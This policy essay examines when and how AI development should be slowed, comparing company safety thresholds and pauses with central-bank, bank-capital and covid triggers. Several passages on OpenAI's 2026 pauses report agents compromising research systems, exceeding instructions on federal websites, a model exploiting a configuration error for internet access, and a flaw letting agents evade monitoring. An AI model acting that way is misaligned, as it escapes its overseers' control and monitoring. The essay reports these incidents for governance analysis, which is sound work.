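In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND draw a similar distinction. They argue that security policy should respond to what models can do, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists. Policies for workers can respond to observed effects, such as displacement and changes in wages. They add that this second approach assumes disruption unfolds over years. Even then, governments would need to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining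 well in advance, because these programmes take years to legislate and set up.

A test at the end of training comes too late to warn of what a model does during training, or of a thief who copies it before the results arrive. For open-weight models, the official result can come after the release. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, finished its assessment on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July, a month after the model became available to download.

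The timing was better for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from those 11 days. Z.ai later held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks so that vetted security partners could test it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These gaps are short, but they allow testing before the weights are published, which nobody can reverse.

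A model can also do harm inside the company that built it. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the British and American government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track those companies used internally. A trigger tied to release would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside OpenAI's test environment. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments evaluate internal models continuously and interview technical staff.

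Some labour-market data can give early warning, because hiring moves before unemployment does. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks, and 15 leave each year to retire or take other jobs. If it stops recruiting in January, the drop shows up in hiring figures published in early March. By the end of December it still has 85 clerks and has dismissed nobody. If it then dismisses 40 of them, the hiring figures will have given nearly ten months' warning. That warning could help the 40, but it comes too late for some of the people who would have applied for jobs in January.

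### How long before everyone has it?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when a leading model first gains an ability and when that ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". The cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls so quickly that keeping a dangerous ability from terrorists permanently would require increasingly intrusive government controls, eventually on ordinary gaming computers. Toner would instead use the buffer to build defences, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and improving security at power companies.

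Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait longer before making an ability widely available, and better forecasts can let defenders start preparing before the ability appears.

Open-weight models are a good guide to the buffer's length, because nobody can control who uses them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* make similar comparisons.

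| Source | Comparison | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
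| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The buffer for hacking seems to have shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. But AISI does not know whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos made in April 2026.

The true buffer may be longer than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. That extra time helps defenders only if the company tells them. Similarly, Clymer and colleagues say that the useful time for governments runs from when a company discloses a dangerous ability to when that ability spreads.

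In biology the buffer may be much shorter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI ran in August 2025. OpenAI's open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. This one test may not be able to distinguish the models' abilities, but its results don't support assuming a six-month buffer.

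Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to patch a flaw, so a six-month buffer is ample for known flaws at a well-run company. It doesn't help organisations that never finish patching. Other defences take much longer, and Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. If a defence takes 24 months and the buffer lasts six, work has to start 18 months before any model has the ability. No test of an existing model can give that much warning, so the warning has to come from a forecast.

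Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive together with economic disruption, and defenders might fail to keep up. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could do harm on the day the ability first appears, with no buffer.

### What a pause in training cannot undo

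Pausing new training does little about a model that people have already downloaded. If every company had stopped training on the day CAISI published its summary, GLM-5.2 would have remained just as capable. AISI points out that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, copy it and run it where nobody can monitor them. GLM-5.2 had almost no safeguards to begin with. It refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

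It might even have become more dangerous. Toner warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A closed model is easier to deal with because its developer can add filters or withdraw it, but these steps restrict release and use and don't require a pause in training.

A training pause can also shorten the buffer for the next dangerous ability. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of the best open-weight developer and pauses for four months while the other carries on. The leader reaches the next ability four months late, but the open-weight developer still reaches it, and the public gets it, on the original date. Defenders therefore have the ability for two months before the public does, instead of six. The pause would work better if the open-weight developer also paused, or if that developer relied on copying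 the leader's models. Holding back only the open weights for four months would instead lengthen the buffer from six months to ten.

### How sure to be before slowing

Waiting for confirmation uses up lead time, but acting without it produces more false alarms. A simple rule compares the harm from each. Let p be the probability that a slowdown is needed, C the harm from a needless slowdown, and L the loss that a needed slowdown prevents, minus the harm the slowdown itself causes.

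Slowing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the slowdown is wasted if nobody needed it. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Slowing is therefore better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 19, the bar is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If L is also 1, the bar is 50 per cent. Two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about slowing down if one thinks the harm would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks the two would be equally bad.

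Under this rule, a weak signal can be enough to justify acting when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose 2 per cent of new models have a dangerous ability, and a quick test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models but also 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, it flags 18 dangerous ones and 196 harmless ones, so a flagged model has about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is above a threshold of 5 per cent but far below one of 50 per cent.

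Waiting for more evidence is riskier when the harm can't be undone. A government that waits three months for better employment data can still help most of the people who lose jobs in the meantime, but if a dangerous model's weights become public during those months, no one can retrieve them.

A late slowdown also has to meet a higher bar, because it prevents less harm. If L was 19 and a slowdown can now prevent only a tenth as much harm, L falls to 1.9 and the bar rises from 5 to about 34 per cent. Someone who waits until the danger is certain may therefore find that the case for slowing has weakened.

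The laboratory trial shows what acting early can cost. Only 5.2 per cent of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. A company that had halted development after o3's benchmark result would have had little to show for it. (If 40 people had the internet group's success rate, two or more would succeed about three times in four. The invented trigger of two novices in 40 therefore needs a comparison group without AI.)

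But the trial did not settle the matter. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models in the trial had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice of the same kind. The firm answer took eight months and was about models that were already out of date.

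A threshold of 5 per cent also means that, when the evidence only just meets it, 19 in 20 slowdowns will be needless. People may stop complying after the third or fourth, and the rule doesn't account for that risk. Short, narrow measures reduce the problem. Holding back one model for two weeks, as Z.ai did, is far less disruptive than stopping all training for a year, and developers can use the time to run better tests. A longer slowdown can then require stronger evidence.

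### Does delay cost lives?

Critics of this reasoning say it sets C far too low. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that people could misuse AI, but argues that extraordinary government intervention is extremely burdensome. Nuclear controls have required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable partly because weapons need enriched uranium. Sarma and colleagues add that many losses from precaution are invisible, since nobody can count the discoveries researchers never pursued. They warn that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

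The most serious of these harms is loss of life. Suppose that faster AI progress would save 100,000 people a year through better medicine. A six-month slowdown would then lead to 50,000 deaths, whether or not it was needed. If a needed slowdown would prevent an attack that kills 10 million people, slowing down is justified when the chance that it is needed is above about 0.5 per cent. If the attack would kill 100,000, that chance has to be above 50 per cent. These figures are assumptions, but they show that calling a harm "catastrophic" is not enough to justify acting on weak evidence. The harm has to be large compared with the harm from delay, and the deaths of patients during a delay are as irreversible as deaths in an attack.

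The objection is strongest against broad slowdowns. A pause in all training delays medical research along with weapons advice. Filtering dangerous biology questions, or delaying the release of one model's weights, leaves most medical research unaffected. The objection also applies to a slowdown that only postpones the attack. If defenders don't use the extra six months, the 10 million people still die, only later, and L is much smaller than it seemed.

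People worried about job losses have the opposite complaint, that the rule treats unemployment as if it did no lasting harm. They are right that some of the harm is permanent. In the earlier example, roughly 26,500 office jobs for young people disappeared each quarter (380,000 over about 43 months). If each young person who misses out on such a job loses $2,500 a year for ten years, or $25,000 in total, each quarter spent waiting for better data would cost young workers about $660 million.

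A government should compare that loss with the losses from slowing adoption by mistake. Because the loss grows steadily and the government can repay much of it, it may be worth waiting a quarter or two to find out whether AI or high interest rates are to blame. Waiting three years for the same answer, at a cost of about $8 billion, makes little sense.

The case for waiting fails if jobs disappear much faster. Sarma and colleagues consider a future in which AI automates a wide range of office work so suddenly that comparable new jobs don't appear soon enough to help. Losing the same 380,000 jobs in six months would cost nearly $5 billion a quarter, and losses across the whole office workforce would cost many times more. Aid might also come too late to keep people in the labour force. A government should treat a harm that large and hard to reverse like the catastrophes and act on weaker evidence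 of it, such as a sharp fall in hiring across many occupations at once.

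## Have triggers held when they were reached?

Triggers have held most reliably when a law applied them automatically. AI companies have acted on some of their own thresholds, mostly by adding safeguards, but the clearest halts in training came after security incidents. Central bankers and bank regulators usually keep the right to overrule their numerical thresholds, and they have used that right.

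### Anthropic adds safeguards and drops a promise

In May 2025 Anthropic acted on a threshold it had set in advance. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, so its rules required it to move the model from the second level of safeguards to the third. At the second level, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded against opportunistic theft. The third was also meant to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not states.

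The threshold does not seem to have delayed the model. Anthropic announced the stricter safeguards alongside its release, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025). An if-then commitment is supposed to work this way when the safeguards are ready in time. But the release did not show whether Anthropic would have held the model back if the safeguards had not been ready, which is when the commitment would have been hardest to keep.

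Anthropic dropped a related commitment from 2023, to define its fourth level by the time it reached the third. A critical essay, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out had no public definition of the fourth level. Anthropic still said it had ruled out that the model needed that level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. The company may have had good technical reasons for the revision, but without a public definition, outsiders could not check whether the model needed the fourth level.

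In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, even if its rivals did not pause. No threshold or incident prompted the change. The company's main reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help. At the same time, most of its automated tests of AI research ability were already saturated, so it was losing the means to show that its models were below a threshold.

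The critics reply that a promise to pause alone matters only when rivals carry on, because if everyone stops together, nobody has to make a sacrifice. Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, so their existence can't explain why a promise that made sense then no longer did. Keeping the promise had come to require a larger sacrifice. Anthropic can answer that it would be worse to keep a promise on paper that it did not expect to honour. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but it is also an admission that the earlier promise could not bind the company once the sacrifice became large.

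### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because a security incident came less than three weeks before the company concluded that a model might have crossed its highest threshold for hacking. On 20 July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. The incident is the likelier cause of that pause, because OpenAI had not yet reached its conclusion about the threshold.

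On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that level. OpenAI restricted Astra to its most secure environments, and many jobs stopped until engineers had moved them there. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested behaviour and safeguards in smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over hacking.

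So a threshold set in advance did slow the training of one model, but it barely reduced the computing power that OpenAI used. The Next Web reports that in the week after 7 August, Astra-class models received 59.2 per cent less computing power and other models received 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, they lost about 59 and the others gained about 50. That gain is 17.2 per cent of about 290 units, so the total fell from roughly 390 units to 380, or by just over 2 per cent. Some of the computing power may have gone to safety research. But a company that slows one model can speed up others, so a trigger meant to slow AI development as a whole would have to cover all of a company's models.

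On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the highest level in the company's framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, 27 days after first suspecting that it had reached that level. The release did not necessarily break the framework's rules, which left OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

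Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as its models approached the levels the framework described. A trigger is a weak constraint if the company it binds can rewrite it when a model reaches it, although the new rules could be stricter, and the breach had exposed a real weakness in how OpenAI monitored training. Chief executive Sam Altman described the commitment even more loosely in a post quoted by Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), writing that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety".

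An incident, rather than a threshold, prompted the next pause, though reports differ on which incident. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026), the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which would mean it began around 20 September, several days before the announcement.

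OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test its defences, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The test was serious, but OpenAI designed it and decided when it had passed. On 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, Reuters reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

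During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

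| Decision | What prompted it | What slowed | Who decided when to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A threshold it could not rule out | Nothing visible, as safeguards were ready at release | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Neither a threshold nor an incident | Nothing, as it removed a promise to pause | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | An incident | Reinforcement learning on the newest models, for two weeks | OpenAI |
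| OpenAI, August 2026 | A threshold it could not rule out, soon after an incident | Much of the work on Astra | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (training) | An incident | Training of the most capable models, for 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (release) | Its researchers' concerns | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |

OpenAI deserves credit for stopping training more than once without a law requiring it. These pauses show that a company can stop training and resume within weeks. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for a year, or stop because of a test result before anything had gone wrong.

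### How firmly companies had promised to halt

Most companies never made a firm commitment that they could have broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of its standards is that a company should commit to pausing development or release if it can't achieve the safeguards that a threshold requires.

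Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

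Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because AI companies' frameworks are new, while aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules. The scores are also based on what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with a vague framework could still behave cautiously. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so firmer promises were possible at the time.

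Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. They warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose three companies' frameworks each allow them to relax a safeguard once a competitor has released a similar model without it. If a fourth company releases such a model, all three can relax the safeguard and still comply with their frameworks. Anthropic received the top score before it removed its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

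### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 per cent

Central banks have more experience of tying decisions to a published number. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve tried to convince borrowers that interest rates would stay low by saying it expected to keep its main rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent. This applied only if the Fed forecast inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent and people's long-term inflation expectations stayed steady. Unemployment was then nearly 8 per cent, and the Fed did not expect it to reach 6.5 per cent until about mid-2015.

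US unemployment reached the Fed's 6.5 per cent threshold more than a year earlier than expected. By February 2014 it was 6.7 per cent, partly because some people had stopped looking for work. Inflation was only about 1 per cent, and the Fed did not want to suggest that it would raise rates soon. In March it dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. Unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent the next month, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5 per cent.

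The Fed technically kept its word. It had promised not to raise interest rates too early, and Ben Bernanke, its chairman in 2012, had explained at the start that it would not automatically raise them when unemployment reached 6.5 per cent. The threshold worked well while unemployment was far above it, because borrowers knew what to expect. As unemployment approached 6.5 per cent, the threshold became a problem because the unemployment rate no longer tracked the health of the whole labour market, which the Fed cared about.

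The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated the unemployment rate, so the Fed could not alter the reported rate. But the Fed had chosen the threshold itself and could replace it at any meeting. One voting member, Narayana Kocherlakota, objected to the new wording because he thought it made the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 per cent less credible. A slowdown of AI meant to last until unemployment fell to a set level would have the same problem.

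### A formula that regulators may ignore

Bank regulators have a trigger with an exact formula and no obligation to follow it. Banks must have enough capital, meaning money from shareholders and past profits, to absorb losses on their loans. In 2010 the Basel Committee, through which regulators from the main economies agree common standards, added a buffer that should grow during a lending boom and shrink in a crisis. The indicator is the gap between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio, in percentage points. Up to a gap of 2 points, the guide gives a buffer of zero. From 10 points up, it gives 2.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

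buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points raises the capital requirement by 1.25 per cent of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $200 billion of these assets would need another $2.5 billion of capital.

Regulators use the result as a starting point and then decide for themselves. Hong Kong's regulator followed the guide. The gap there was well above 10 points, the level at which the guide sets the full buffer, and the regulator raised the buffer in yearly steps from 0.625 per cent in 2016 to the full 2.5 per cent in January 2019. China's gap reached about 30 points in 2016, but its regulators didn't set up the scheme until 2020 and then started it at zero. Canada's gap also passed 10 points in 2016. Its regulators left this buffer at zero, though in 2018 they disclosed a separate buffer of 1.5 per cent for the largest banks.

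The Bank of England departed from the guide in the other direction. Credit in Britain was far below its trend, so the formula gave zero, but the Bank had raised the buffer to 1 per cent by the end of 2018 because it thought risks were no longer unusually low. In March 2020 it cut the buffer back to zero so that banks could keep lending through the pandemic.

That crisis also showed why regulators want discretion. In a country with credit of 150 and GDP of 100, the ratio of credit to GDP is 150 per cent. If GDP falls by a tenth and credit stays the same, the ratio rises to 167 per cent and the gap widens by up to 17 points, although nobody has borrowed more. An automatic rule would have required banks to build up capital when regulators most wanted them to lend.

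But discretion makes it easy to do nothing. Businesses notice at once if loans become more expensive, while nobody can identify a banking crisis that a buffer prevented. European law reduces this problem by requiring national authorities to publish the formula's result every quarter and publicly justify the buffer they set, though they can still ignore the result.

### Germany's emergency brake

Germany used the same infection threshold twice, first without a national law and then with one. In early March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to tighten covid restrictions in any district with more than 100 reported infections a week per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The states were responsible for applying the agreement, and several softened it or didn't apply it. North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, let districts above 100 keep shops open to customers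 who had tested negative. Merkel publicly criticised the states and asked parliament for a federal rule.

The federal law came into force on 23 April, when the national figure was above 160. Once a district had been above 100 for three days, restrictions applied automatically two days later. They included a curfew from ten at night, limits on private meetings and the closure of many businesses. At 165, most schools had to stop teaching in person. The restrictions ended after a district had spent five working days in a row below 100. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, published the figures, so anyone could check whether a district had reached a threshold.

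Most districts were above 100 when the law began, so the trigger took effect almost everywhere, and it held. State leaders who disliked it could no longer opt out. By mid-May the national figure was below 100, though the law was probably not the only reason, because vaccination was speeding up and the weather was getting warmer. But whether a trigger works as a policy is separate from whether people obey it. In November 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfew, the limits on meetings and the school closures.

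The law expired on 30 June. The infection rate passed 100 again in late October and was above 400 by the end of November, but there was no longer an automatic brake. Lawmakers had switched their attention to hospital admissions, since vaccinated people were much less likely to become seriously ill, and an infection rate of 100 therefore meant fewer serious cases in October than it had in April.

### What made the difference

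| Trigger | Legal force | Who took the reading | Cost of obeying | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons threshold, 2025 | Weak | The company | Low, as safeguards were ready | None needed | Obeyed |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold, 2026 | Weak | The company | Some delay to one model | The company judged its safeguards adequate | Partly slowed training, then release |
| Fed's 6.5 per cent | None | A separate agency | Higher rates too soon, if markets took it as a signal | Unclear once unemployment reached it | Dropped as it drew near |
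| Bank capital buffer | Regulators can impose it but need not | Statisticians and regulators | Dearer lending | Regulators decide | Followed in Hong Kong but not in China |
| German agreement, March 2021 | None until states acted | A national agency | High | Set in the agreement | Several states did not follow it |
| German law, April 2021 | Automatic | A national agency | High | Five working days below 100 | Obeyed |

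The two German cases are the best evidence that legal force matters, because the threshold, the disease and the agency publishing the figures were the same in both. The comparison is imperfect because infections more than doubled between the agreement and the law, from about 65 per 100,000, which gave politicians and the public more reason to accept restrictions in April. Even so, the law bound the states that had avoided the agreement.

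Having an outsider measure whether a threshold has been reached helps only if the rule also requires a specific response to the result. The Fed had an independent measurer and still dropped its numerical threshold. For AI companies, even the measurement is in doubt, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's own staff decided whether their models had crossed a threshold. Both companies cautiously acted when they could not rule it out. An outside measurer would matter more if a company had a strong incentive to conclude that a model was just below the threshold.

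The burden of obeying a trigger matters most when the trigger has no legal force. Anthropic followed its threshold when it could release the model anyway, but dropped its promise to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind. Hong Kong made its buffer easier to bear by phasing it in over several years. Developers are therefore more likely to obey a trigger that starts with a two-week delay, and lengthens it only if outside testers find a problem, than one that immediately stops all training. However, a short delay prevents less harm.

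Germany's restrictions were easier to accept because each district knew exactly what it had to achieve to have them lifted. OpenAI's condition, that it be confident in its safeguards, was much vaguer, but it was workable because OpenAI decided whether it had been met. If a government had imposed the same condition, the company could have spent months arguing about how much confidence was enough. Giving the law itself an expiry date is riskier, because if the danger returns after that date, as infections did in Germany, legislators have to pass the rule again.

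California has begun to give the companies' promises some legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine would cover only about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, based on Josh You's estimate of that spending. A company that would lose weeks of progress by pausing would lose much less by paying the fine.

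## Who may decide what triggers a slowdown?

Elected bodies have the best claim to decide which harms justify slowing AI and how much risk is too much. Independent experts have the best claim to judge whether a trigger has been met. Companies know the most about their own models, but they have too much at stake to make any of these decisions alone.

Which harms should count is a question of values. A virologist can estimate how many people an engineered virus might kill, but has no special authority on whether to slow AI to save translators' jobs. Polls can't settle that either, because the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Legislators have to weigh the harms against each other, defend their decision and face the voters afterwards.

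Setting the limit also takes expertise. Suppose experts estimate that a lenient limit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, while a strict one cuts this to 1 in 10,000 but delays new medicines by six months. They can defend those estimates, but which limit is right depends on how people weigh safety against earlier treatment.

Companies can still make useful proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Under their proposal, developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The problem arises when a company also makes the final decision on where the limits are.

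Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold takes a value judgment as well as facts. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. More expertise would not have settled whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research 1.97-fold or twofold. A law could settle such cases in advance, for example by requiring the developer to show that the model is below the threshold.

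Britain divides control of inflation in a similar way. The government sets the target, the statistics office measures inflation, and the Bank of England sets interest rates, so voters know which institution to blame for each kind of mistake.

The US government has left most of this decision to the companies. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that the companies were responsible for making AI safe, and opposed a moratorium (Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also considered safety the companies' responsibility and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). An elected government may decide not to act, but that leaves executives who answer to shareholders to decide how much risk everyone else bears.

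### A narrow power to stop dangerous models

A trigger based on weapons capabilities is easier to agree on than one based on jobs, because people who disagree about almost everything else agree that nobody should help terrorists make a virus. Such a trigger also limits officials, since an agency that can block models only for a few listed dangers can't easily use that power to protect a favoured industry.

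Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification relies on this narrowness. Passengers can't inspect a plane's software, but they accept a regulator's inspection because the purpose is clear and the safety record is public.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and two of the company's pilots misled the regulator about new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

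AI is harder to certify than aircraft. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a bad certification process eventually shows up in accident figures, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a test prevented. Many of the people who could check a test of a model's weapons capabilities work for AI companies, and publishing the details could help an attacker. A partial remedy is to give several outside groups the secret evidence and let each publish whether it agrees with the verdict. METR did something close to this with Anthropic's private report on research speed.

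### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules or regulators to its own advantage. Sacks wrote that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half.

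Whether the start-up has to pay depends on whom the law covers. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill written by Anthropic that classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Renting 10,000 chips for the 29 days needed to reach that threshold would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

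Sacks has a good argument against a threshold based on computing power alone, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's June plan, which covered only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. Exempting small companies has a drawback, though. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain.

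Sacks would rather rely on product liability to keep AI companies in check than make them seek approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under liability law, no official has to set a threshold, because courts decide after the harm has happened. That works for a faulty chatbot, but a company that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims. Amodei wants both approval and liability, and writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

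Capture can also take the form of a slowdown that protects whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was winning the race. Suppose the leading company is 10 points ahead of its rival on a capability index and both gain 10 points a year, so the rival is a year behind. A speed limit that halves both rates leaves the gap at 10 points but puts the rival two years behind. A fixed cap on capability has the opposite effect, because the leader has to stop at the cap while the rival catches up.

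This lets outsiders judge a proposal without guessing at motives. Amodei's waiting period is a speed limit, so it would tend to preserve a lead if it applied equally to everyone. But Anthropic recommended the 10²⁵ threshold while expecting it to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, which is hard to explain as self-interest.

Anthropic's draft bill became public only because somebody leaked it to the press. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that policymakers had wanted to see its proposals written as a bill (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Companies often supply such drafts, and legislators can reject them. But this one would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. A month later,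 Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. If public criticism contributed to that position, that influence is a good reason to publish such drafts from the start.

The broadest attack on Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. The signatories also say that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

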